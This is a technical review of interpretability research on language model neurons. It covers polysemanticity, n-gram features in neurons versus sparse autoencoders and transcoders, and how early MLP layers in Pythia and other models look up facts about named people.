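Polysemantic neurons also occur outside Pythia. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that neurons in a random sample of 50 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet typically responded in several unrelated contexts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the weights of individual neurons in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into "channels", each associated with a small set of tokens. Removing one channel could switch off a neuron's response to one concept while leaving its other responses intact.

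To check the channels, they had a language model write text matching each channel's description and measured whether it activated the neuron more than neutral text did. It did for 46% of channels in layer 4 of Gemma and 71% in layer 18 of Llama. They suggest that early neurons may be harder to separate because their representations are more distributed. But the figure for layer 18 of Gemma was only 47%, so the difference may come from the models rather than the layer depth.

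Some apparent polysemanticity comes from shared words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences in nine models, including three from the Pythia family. Activations were more similar for the same word used with different meanings, such as a river bank and a financial bank, than for two different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2 the effect was strongest in the early layers. A neuron that responds to both "social security" and "national security" may therefore be detecting the word "security", which would not be evidence of superposition. But a shared word cannot explain a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

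Two studies from the interpretability company Goodfire reach a different conclusion about how common polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have either a single function or one that matters far more than the others.

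Both studies concentrate on strong activations, which have most of the effect on the model's output, and this could explain part of the disagreement. Other inputs activated each of the three "social security" neurons more strongly than the compound did, so a study of a neuron's strongest activations might miss its response to the compound. But that response may not matter much to the model's predictions if weaker activations have little effect on the model.

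## Do neuron surveys and learned dictionaries find the same n-gram features?

Neuron surveys and learned dictionaries both find features for short token sequences in early layers, but their results differ on how often a single neuron represents one. A survey of Meta's OPT models found neurons that respond to very few n-grams, especially in the largest models. Learned dictionaries break a layer's activations into more directions than the layer has neurons. In a smaller Google model, one dictionary has features for more than a thousand common bigrams, but almost no neuron responds most strongly to any of them.

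### A nonlinearity that discourages sharing

The researchers who named detokenization were trying to train models with more readable neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layers with one that favours features carried by a single neuron:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The fraction gives each neuron a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and the neuron with the largest input gets the largest weight. Suppose a layer has four neurons and a feature has strength 2. If one neuron carries the feature, (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of the feature's strength. If all four neurons share it, (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps only 25%.

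To measure the effect, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the new nonlinearity raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

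The change helped most in early layers, where the team had made almost no progress. One early neuron fires on "ing" when the token before it is "Trend", so it detects the word "Trending". Three others respond to "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Some late neurons do the reverse and spell words out. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "stragglers". These are selected examples, and Elhage and colleagues did not count how many neurons detect multi-token words.

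The new nonlinearity by itself made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it, which rescales all the activations together to a standard size, restored the lost performance. But the rescaling can undo the suppression of features spread over many neurons. When no single neuron dominates, all the activations are small, and LayerNorm makes such a feature strong again.

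Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition survived this way. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" and found far more unrelated text among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded.

They also regard the lost and recovered performance as circumstantial evidence of superposition. However, the new nonlinearity would harm even a layer with a dedicated neuron for every feature, because it weakens neurons that are active together. It turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0), so two dedicated neurons would each lose half their strength, which LayerNorm could also restore.

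Making activations sparser does not guarantee interpretable neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation applies to bigrams. Suppose four bigrams are equally common, each is followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects one bigram, the model predicts perfectly after that bigram and guesses among three tokens after the others, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron detects two bigrams, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated bigrams.

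### Token and trigram detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues surveyed the neurons of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive, meaning active, or exactly zero. Across more than five million tokens of text, they recorded which n-gram had just ended whenever a neuron was active.

A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of these tokens activated it at least 95% of the time. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, or about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" with or without a capital letter. The token detectors in any single layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but those in all layers together cover more than 10,000, because each layer covers mostly tokens that the layers below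 it do not.

For trigrams, they used the same test but allowed up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models again had more detectors, and the number of trigrams covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. For bigrams, they reported how many it takes to account for each neuron's activations, and this number was lower in larger models.

A trigram detector in this sense may not be dedicated to one trigram, since the 50 can be unrelated. A neuron that detects a single rare token, regardless of context, could also pass the test. If the token occurs only 40 times in the data, at most 40 different trigrams end in it. The survey is therefore better evidence of dedicated neurons for single words than for n-grams.

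It also could not have found polysemantic neurons like those Gurnee and colleagues reported for compound words, because a neuron that responds to thousands of phrases fails the test. The two studies are compatible if early layers contain both kinds of neuron.

Voita and colleagues also found many neurons that never activated on 20 million tokens, including more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers of the largest model. If these neurons are spare, those layers lack the usual reason for superposition, which is a shortage of neurons. But some of the inactive neurons may detect n-grams too rare to appear in the sample. Others may be unusable, since a ReLU neuron that is never active gets no training signal that could make it active again.

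More than 80% of the token detectors have outputs that point away from the token they detect. The "weather" neuron, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". This could contribute to the loss of token information that Feucht and colleagues call erasure. It cannot be the whole cause, because token detectors respond in any context, while erasure is strongest at the last token of a word or name.

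The results also depend on the model's design. The other OPT models normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, but the 350-million-parameter model normalises it afterwards. That model had no silent neurons, and its neurons did not respond selectively to small sets of n-grams.

### N-grams in learned dictionaries

The most common kind of learned dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation vector *x* as a sum of directions:

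*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is its strength, which the autoencoder computes with a ReLU or a similar function. Bricken and colleagues penalised both the error and the total strength of the features during training, so only a few features are active at once. They broke the activations of a 512-neuron layer into as many as 131,072 features. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

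*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that English features in layers 0 and 2 mostly represent punctuation, function words, parts of words and common short phrases. In layers 4 and 8, they shift towards longer phrases, including idiomatic ones.

N-gram features can make up much of a dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a widely used set of dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. Among the first 21 features for layer 8, one responds to "Pier", another to the token after "sorry" or "apologize", and a third to the "s" in expressions such as "20s".

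Such estimates depend heavily on the definition. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined dictionaries from the same set and found only 364 single-token features among 294,912, 91% of them in layer 0. It counted a feature only if one complete word dominated the feature's strongest activations. With looser thresholds and word fragments included, the count rose to 7,171.

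The most direct comparison of neurons and dictionary features for n-grams is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). On 113 general probing tasks, neurons did at least as well on average as transcoder features. Transcoders consistently did better only on tasks that involved detecting bigrams, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test of 1,500 bigrams from web text.

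Each bigram had 1,600 true examples and 1,600 near misses. Half of the near misses lacked the first word, and half lacked the second. The table gives the range of average AUROC scores over layers 0–5. It also gives the share of bigrams for which the best single neuron or feature had the bigram in its strongest example from ordinary text.

| Model | Units | AUROC, one unit | AUROC, eight units | Bigram in strongest example |
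|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder features | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

A unit that responded only to the second word would score just 0.75, because it could not rank the true examples above the near misses that lack the first word. The best transcoder features must therefore use information about both words.

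Like the compound-word neurons in Pythia, some of these neurons separate a bigram fairly well from its near misses but activate more strongly on other text. Eight neurons together do about as well as one transcoder feature in Gemma. This is good evidence that the information is distributed across neurons, and it covers far more phrases than the 21 compounds in the earlier study.

These results may not conflict with the OPT survey, because both models have about four billion parameters and the number of trigrams with a detector in OPT jumped only at 30 billion. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 128 small groups of neurons in every layer. Together, these groups contain about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. In this model, the best neuron's strongest example contained the bigram in 20.1%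 of cases.

One would expect this if neurons share n-grams partly because neurons are scarce. But the models also differ in training and design, and a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model can respond only to tokens routed to its expert.

### Can a dictionary feature confirm superposition?

A dictionary can contain a bigram feature spread over several neurons even if the layer has no superposition. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, with activations *x* and *y*. The first is 1 if the previous token is "social", the second is 1 if the current token is "security", and otherwise they are 0. Three dictionary features can reconstruct these activations exactly:

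| Feature | Strength | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Social" without "security" | ReLU(*x* − *y*) | (1, 0) |
| "Security" without "social" | ReLU(*y* − *x*) | (0, 1) |
| "Social security" | √2 · ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

After "social security", the third feature has a strength of 1.41 and the other two are inactive. Without the third feature, the dictionary would need one feature of strength 1 for each word, for a total of 2. The penalty on total strength therefore favours a separate feature for the bigram, and the reduction in the penalty grows with the bigram's frequency. The dictionary ends up with three features for two neurons, but its own ReLU detects the bigram. A transcoder could do the same, since the MLP input contains information about both tokens.

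Dooms and Wilhelm give a related reason to expect many n-gram features. Some short n-grams occur over a million times more often than others in the training text, so a dictionary can reduce its average error most by reconstructing the common ones well. In GPT-2, the error was lower for more frequent tokens, though this trend was less clear for bigrams.

They then gave each token its own fixed vector, which the dictionary adds to its reconstruction, so the features no longer had to represent the current token. Fewer than 5% of the features in the new dictionaries responded to any single token on its own, and more of them needed at least three tokens of context. These differences came from the dictionary, since the model was the same.

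Training choices also affect the bigram results. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained with a method that requires smaller portions of the dictionary to work on their own. A standard transcoder had similar AUROC scores, but the bigram appeared in the strongest example of its best features in only 2.6% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the transcoder in the table. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents these bigrams.

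Frequency is only part of the explanation, at least for single words. Cho and colleagues found that single-token features tend to represent words of middling frequency, and statistical tests ruled out a simple match to word frequency. Deleting these features also lowered the model's score for the corresponding word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models and dictionaries, so most of the features affect predictions. The same experiment on bigram features would show whether the model relies on them.

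Training the dictionary again from a different random start is another check that could separate features of the model from products of the method. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, only about 8% of a transcoder's roughly 256,000 features had a close match in a second run, and most of those corresponded to single neurons. Bigram features in the early layers might be more stable across runs.

The other check is to train dictionaries on a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia models and still found features for one or a few tokens, so such features do not require learned computation in the model. Random attention heads also mix information from neighbouring tokens, which might produce some bigram features.

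Even if every matching bigram feature in Gemma 3 4B is real, there are too few to demonstrate superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features for 1,134 of the 1,500 bigrams they tested (75.6%), across six layers with a total of 61,440 neurons. They chose the 1,500 from 11,614 bigrams that were frequent enough and had enough near misses. If the same rate held for all 11,614, the total would be about 8,800, still fewer than the 10,240 neurons in a single layer. The transcoder for each layer has about 262,000 features, but its designers chose that number, so it isn't evidence of how many features the model represents.

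## How does a model get from a name to a fact?

In Pythia 2.8B, attention heads in the first two layers copy the earlier tokens of an athlete's name to its last token, and the next five MLP layers turn the combined tokens into a vector that contains the athlete's sport. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) found this in *Fact Finding*, using the names of 1,500 athletes. They chose the task to study superposition in a real model, but they could not explain how the neurons in those five layers compute the sport.

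Facts about people seemed promising to study because many unrelated people share a first name or a surname. "Adam" could begin Adam Smith or Adam Driver, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can recall much. There are always more facts to learn, so a model benefits from compressing them. The model also never has to recall the sports of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, so the two facts don't have to interfere.

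Earlier work had suggested roughly where models recall facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a factual prompt until GPT-2 XL could no longer answer correctly, then restored its original activations a few at a time. Among the MLP layers, restoring the middle ones at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues described "subject enrichment", in which early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

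Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing the weights of one MLP layer, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. In later experiments described in Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, edits at other locations also changed the fact. Nanda has objected that such edits insert a stronger fact that overrides the old one. None of this work explained how individual neurons in the early layers look up a fact.

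### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and continued with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, although the 50% threshold limited their number.

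The team worked backwards from the answer. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and measured the direct effect on the answer. Only a few attention heads had a large effect, and these mostly read from the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16. Multiplying this head's weights by the model's output weights gives one direction for each sport, so the team could read the sport from the vector at the last name token without training a probe.

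They then simplified the earlier layers step by step. The table shows how often the three directions still gave the correct sport.

| Simplification, each added to those above | Read after layer 6 | Read after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sport from the last name token | About 90% | 98% |
| Remove the text before the name, and fix attention outputs from layer 2 onwards at their averages | 85% | 94% |
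| Fix the output of the layer 1 MLP at its average | 81% | 90% |

Removing the earlier text reduced performance only slightly, which shows that the model retrieves the sport when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt has mentioned sport. But removing the attention outputs of layer 0 or layer 1 ruined performance, because the last token then had no information about the rest of the name.

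For names of two tokens, the team could also fix the attention weights at their average values. The input to layer 2 then became a simple sum:

*h* = *E*₁(first name) + *E*₂(surname) + constant

*E*₁ and *E*₂ are lookup tables with one vector per token. Their vectors point in different directions, so the model can distinguish "Duncan" the first name from "Duncan" the surname. After the sum of a name's two vectors passed through MLP layers 2 to 6, the three sport directions gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

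Extraction is more complicated than this reduced circuit. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that factual recall combines several independent mechanisms, whose contributions add up to favor the correct answer. But the lookup happens before extraction, and the reduced circuit isolates it well.

### Why the model needs an AND

The sum contains both halves of the name, but no linear readout of it can handle every combination. Let *S* be a linear score for basketball. Because each name contributes a fixed amount,

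*S*(Michael Jordan) + *S*(Tim Duncan) = *S*(Michael Duncan) + *S*(Tim Jordan)

If a model scored how likely a name is to belong to a basketball player by adding separate scores for the first and last names, it could not give both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan a score above some threshold without doing the same for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. To avoid this error, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together.

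Some names hint at the athlete's sport even without this step. A linear probe trained on the summed tokens identified the sport of about 50% of held-out athletes, compared with 33% by chance. A surname that belongs to one famous athlete may encode the sport in its embedding. For other names, the model has to look up the combination of tokens.

Nanda and colleagues proposed two ways the five MLP layers might do this, one of which is *single-step detokenization*. In this hypothesis, many neurons each act as an AND gate for several athletes and add all the facts the model has stored about them to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues proposed a shared code for compound words, and this hypothesis extends it to the neurons' outputs. A neuron for (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan) would promote Tim Duncan's facts even when the name was Michael Jordan. But each athlete would activate a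 different set of neurons, so the correct facts would add up and the errors would mostly cancel.

In *hash and lookup*, a model gets from a name to a fact in two stages. A hash function scrambles its inputs so that similar ones get unrelated outputs. The first MLP layers would do this to names, giving "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" nearly perpendicular vectors despite their shared token. Later layers would then map each scrambled vector to its facts. A basketball neuron's input weights could be the sum of the scrambled vectors for all the basketball players, so that it responds to those players without also responding to every name that combines one player's first name with another's surname.

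The team stated both hypotheses in a strict form so that experiments could contradict them, and did not expect either to be exactly right.

### Tests of single-step detokenization

If every important neuron reads the name directly and writes facts directly, the five layers should work in parallel. To test this, the Google DeepMind team took each pair of MLP layers and replaced what the later one received from the earlier one with an average, while still letting both contribute to the final answer. Performance fell significantly, especially when the team cut the connections from layer 2, so the later layers use what the earlier ones compute.

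This result counts against the strict hypothesis, but layer 2 might not be looking anything up. It might, for example, just double the surname's embedding, and later layers might rely on the doubled version. Cutting the connection would do damage in that case too.

The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. Google DeepMind tested this with nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan:

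- his sport, his league, his team and his shirt number
- the state where he went to college
- the years in which he was drafted and played at the Olympics
- the team he owned and the film he starred in

The team replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average over athletes, one neuron at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of each correct answer. For nearly every pair of facts, the correlation between the two sets of changes was very low. The one moderate correlation was between the draft year, 1984, and the Olympic year, 1992, perhaps because both answers are years.

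A low correlation is weaker evidence that each fact has its own neurons if those neurons are heavily shared between athletes. Suppose each neuron that responds to Jordan adds 1 to the score of each of his facts, but also serves ten other athletes, each of whom raises or lowers the score of any given fact by 1 at random. If only a small share of neurons respond to Jordan, the correlation across all neurons would be about 1/11, or 0.09, even though the same neurons serve every fact. Comparing the sizes of the effects, ignoring sign, would distinguish this case from one with different neurons for each fact. The team looked at scatter plots and saw no apparent relationship, which makes heavy sharing a less likely explanation.

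### The nonlinear excess

The most elaborate test asked whether the neurons that contribute directly to the answer compute the AND themselves. Let A mean that the previous token is "Michael" and B that the current token is "Jordan", and let E be a neuron's average activation over the names that fit a description. The nonlinear excess is

E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(neither)

The excess is a neuron's activation on "Michael Jordan", minus its activations on names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith", plus a correction for its usual activation on other names. If the neuron adds the effects of the two tokens, the excess is 0. If it computes an AND, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for an OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

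Measuring the excess before and after the nonlinearity shows where the AND arises. In the gate ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), the value of *x* + *y* − 1 is 1, 0, 0 and −1 in the four cases, so the excess before the ReLU is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. After the ReLU, the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the excess is 1, so this neuron created the AND. A neuron that passes on an AND from an earlier layer has an excess of 1 both before and after the ReLU.

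The team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames to get roughly 10,000 names. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that can also compute an approximate AND. For each athlete, the team kept the neurons in which this nonlinearity increased the excess, multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 in layer 16, and summed the results. They then compared this sum with the total nonlinear excess in the sport score.

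The median ratio was about 23%, so most of the nonlinear effect came through neurons whose inputs already contained an AND from an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against single-step detokenization, but are wary of relying on it because the calculation compares differences of differences and involved many subjective choices about which neurons to include. One such choice was to set negative values of the excess before the nonlinearity to zero, though their attempts to allow for this did not bring the ratio close to 100%.

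The low ratio and the damage from cutting connections are both compatible with a milder version of the hypothesis. AND neurons in the first few layers could find the sport in one step, and later neurons could amplify the result. The amplifying neurons would receive the output of an AND that had already been computed, so cutting them off from the earlier layers would lower performance. The tests do exclude a lookup in which all the important neurons work directly from the tokens.

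### Tests of hash and lookup

Pure hashing scrambles names without regard to what the model knows about them. A linear probe for the sport should therefore do no better on the scrambled vectors than on the original tokens, until a later layer performs the lookup. The team trained probes after each layer on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, using ten random splits. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, so even the first layers add information about the sport. It still rose markedly between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that some layers specialise in lookup.

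The MLP outputs were also larger for real names than for invented ones, which should not happen under pure hashing. The team made the invented names by recombining first names and surnames from their data, so the model was unlikely to have learned them. The difference in output size was already present in layer 1, before the layers that look up the sport.

A third test supported hashing. If a layer responded linearly to the two tokens, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would have the same midpoint as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The team measured the distance between these midpoints, then divided it by the distance they got when they replaced the swapped names with unrelated unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer fully preserves the linear structure, and a ratio of 1 means the midpoint for the swapped names is no closer than the midpoint for unrelated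 ones.

The outputs of most MLP layers scored 60–70%. When the team randomly shuffled the MLP weights and biases, the scores fell to 20–40%, so training had made the layers break linear structure more than their architecture requires. The residual stream became less linear with depth, as its score rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. Starting from unknown names instead of known ones made no significant difference, as expected if the layers were hashing.

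This test favours hashing over AND neurons less clearly than it might appear to, because a layer full of AND gates would also respond differently to "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan", and so break the linear structure. The team were left with the weaker hypothesis that the early layers partly scramble the name and partly begin to identify the sport, and later layers strengthen the result. They considered this consistent with the evidence but extremely hard to falsify.

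### The baseball neuron

Most of the computation seemed to be spread over many neurons, but neuron 6045 in layer 5 tended to activate more on baseball players than on other athletes, with an AUROC of 89.3%. This score is too high to be luck. If a third of the 1,500 athletes played baseball, the best of about 50,000 neurons unrelated to sport would typically reach only about 57%.

The neuron also affects the model's answers. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. Its output reaches head 20 in layer 16, where it promotes baseball and suppresses football.

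The neuron acts partly as an amplifier. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it responds to a signal similar to the one it writes. Removing its sensitivity to its own output direction and to two baseball directions lowered its AUROC only from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron therefore also uses other information about the name, but this could be an earlier, different representation of "plays baseball" rather than the identities of individual players.

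To distinguish these possibilities, the team removed from each athlete's vector its component in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still separated baseball players from the rest with an AUROC of about 60%. The team later realised that a shared baseball direction could survive this procedure. If each vector is that direction plus random noise, the space spanned by 1,500 noisy vectors may not contain the direction exactly. The result is therefore weaker evidence of lookup than it first seemed, when only information specific to each athlete appeared to remain.

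In wider text, the neuron activated on baseball-like passages in news articles and on passages about some other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team concluded that the neuron probably has more than one meaning, but did not investigate in detail. A reader suggested that "goal" may fit the pattern, since the neuron suppresses American football and goalkeeping is part of soccer. The response to "External" remains unexplained, unless those pages were about baseball.

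### The multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues concluded that an important role of the early layers is to produce a *multi-token embedding*, a vector on the last token of a known unit such as "Michael Jordan" that carries information about the whole unit. It serves the unit as an entry in the embedding table serves a single token. Later layers can extract attributes such as "plays basketball" from this vector by linear projection. The team estimate that the vector largely forms in the first 10–20% of layers. Their test with truncated text partly supports the idea that early layers concentrate on nearby tokens.

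They recommend treating the layers that produce these vectors as a lookup table, and studying what the vectors represent and how later layers use them. After about six or seven months of full-time work, they had essentially given up on explaining how those layers work.

The researchers reasoned that memorisation gives a network little structure to exploit. If a task follows a general rule, the network may compute meaningful intermediate steps that we can look for. No rule gives Tim Duncan's sport from his name, and learning his sport does not help the network learn George Brett's. We should therefore expect to find only the tokens and increasingly accurate versions of the answer between input and output. The researchers also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, and found these networks no easier to interpret.

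This argument explains why the lookup might be unreadable, but doesn't prove that it must be. A network with one neuron per athlete would also memorise facts, and would be easy to understand. The team acknowledged this, but thought such a network would be highly inefficient. They also doubted that sparse autoencoders would solve the problem. An autoencoder might find a feature for "is Michael Jordan", but if that feature is spread over many neurons, explaining how the layer computes it still requires understanding all of them.

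A reader proposed retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport and recording which weights moved. Nanda replied that training might leave the original fact in place and add a new one to cancel it, in which case the changed weights would not show where the original fact was stored. In a later review of the project, he called the results fairly negative and favoured alternatives such as transcoders. He still considered the analysis of the wider circuit one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall.

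### 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge a basic weakness in their study as evidence of superposition. They examined 1,500 facts about athletes in five layers with about 10,000 neurons each, enough to give every athlete more than 30 dedicated neurons. They expected Pythia 2.8B to know more than 50,000 facts in total, but they did not count them or measure how many the five layers look up.

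The experiments give better evidence that the lookup is distributed than that its neurons are shared between facts. Several layers contribute, and no small group of neurons accounts for the result. But a model can spread one fact over many neurons that aren't also used for other facts. To demonstrate sharing, the team would have had to test whether the neurons that matter for Michael Jordan also matter for unrelated people, then show that the people outnumber the neurons.

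Later work on a different model found much more concentrated signals. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single neurons that identify a person, place or other named thing. For each of 200 popular names, they gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", then picked the neuron whose activation on the last token was most consistently far from its usual value. For 99% of the names, this neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

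They then multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number, which reverses its contribution. At a factor of −3, a measure of the model's recall about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The chosen neuron passed a test of this kind for 131 of the 200 names. A single neuron can therefore have a strong and specific effect. But reversing a signal does more damage than removing it, so the test overstates how much the model depends on one neuron.

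In another experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that token an average vector, and activated the neuron for the missing name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. When they activated the neuron for a different name, the rate was 1.8%. They chose the activation strength separately for each name, so 63.3% is an optimistic estimate.

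Some of these neurons may detect a single word rather than the whole name. The published list gives the same neuron for some pairs of names that end in the same word: "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". However, most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, which is hard to explain if that neuron responds only to an exact sequence of tokens.

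The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models that Yona and colleagues tested, so Qwen and Pythia may organise names differently. The choice of names could also matter, because a model might have dedicated neurons for very famous names but look up less common ones with neurons that many names share. Yona and colleagues estimated each neuron's usual activation from 399 generic prompts, which are too few to rule out responses to particular unrelated phrases, so even neurons that seem dedicated to one name may have other functions.

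### MLPs built to store facts

Another way to study the lookup is to construct an MLP that stores a known list of facts and ask how small it can be. Each fact links a key vector *k*, such as one for "France", to a value vector *v*, such as one for "Paris". The MLP stores the fact if its output for *k* has a larger dot product with the correct value vector than with any other value vector.

A counting argument like Adler and Shavit's gives a lower limit on the MLP's size. If each of *F* keys can have any of *F* values, specifying all the values takes *F* log₂ *F* bits, so the MLP needs at least on the order of *F* log *F* parameters. In experiments, the storage of trained language models grew at this optimal rate.

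*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP that reaches the limit for some sets of vectors. The first part of the MLP converts each key into a short code of about log *F* numbers, and the second part expands the code into a vector close enough to the correct value. These MLPs needed 5–150 times fewer parameters than a 2024 construction by Eshaan Nichani and colleagues. Capacity also depended on how closely the value vectors were packed, because similar values are harder to tell apart.

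In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to change a transformer considerably before it could use these MLPs. They removed the residual connections and fixed some of the attention weights, so that the model had to use the MLP and could not store the facts elsewhere. They also found that spreading the value vectors further apart raised capacity but made the MLP harder for the rest of the transformer to use.

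A simpler construction bears more directly on hashing. In Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, neuron *r* multiplies two random projections of its input *z*:

φᵣ(*z*) = (*a*ᵣ · *z*)(*g*ᵣ · *z*)

The vectors *a*ᵣ and *g*ᵣ contain no information about the facts. All the facts are in the output weights, which the researchers calculate so that the layer's output is

Σ *v*ᵢ [φ(*k*ᵢ) · φ(*z*)] ≈ Σ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *z*)²

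The layer compares its input with the key of every stored fact, squares each similarity, and adds up the facts' values, weighted by the squared similarities.

Squaring the similarities between names solves the problem of swapped names. Suppose all first names and surnames have perpendicular vectors, and each full name's vector is the sum of its two parts, scaled to length 1. "Michael Duncan" then has a similarity of ½ with both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan". If the layer added the similarities directly, the basketball score would be ½ + ½ = 1 for Michael Duncan, the same as for Michael Jordan. With squared similarities, Michael Duncan scores ¼ + ¼ = ½, while Michael Jordan still scores 1. A single layer can therefore hash the name with random neurons and look up the fact with its output weights.

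The squared similarities are only approximate, and errors from the other stored facts accumulate. For evenly spread keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that the gap between the correct value's score and its closest competitor's is at least

1 − *C* √(*F* log *F* / (*m* *d*))

Here *m* is the number of neurons, *d* is the dimension of the key and value vectors, and *C* is a constant. The gap stays positive if *m* × *d* is large enough compared with *F* log *F*. The number of neurons can therefore be far smaller than the number of facts when the vectors have many dimensions.

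Each MLP neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. Specifying 50,000 facts, each with 50,000 possible values, takes about 780,000 bits. If each weight held one bit, about 150 neurons would have enough weights for all the facts, whereas using one neuron per fact would take 50,000. The figure of 150 is a lower bound from counting weights, not a design for a working layer, but it shows why the number of neurons is a poor guide to how many facts a layer can store.

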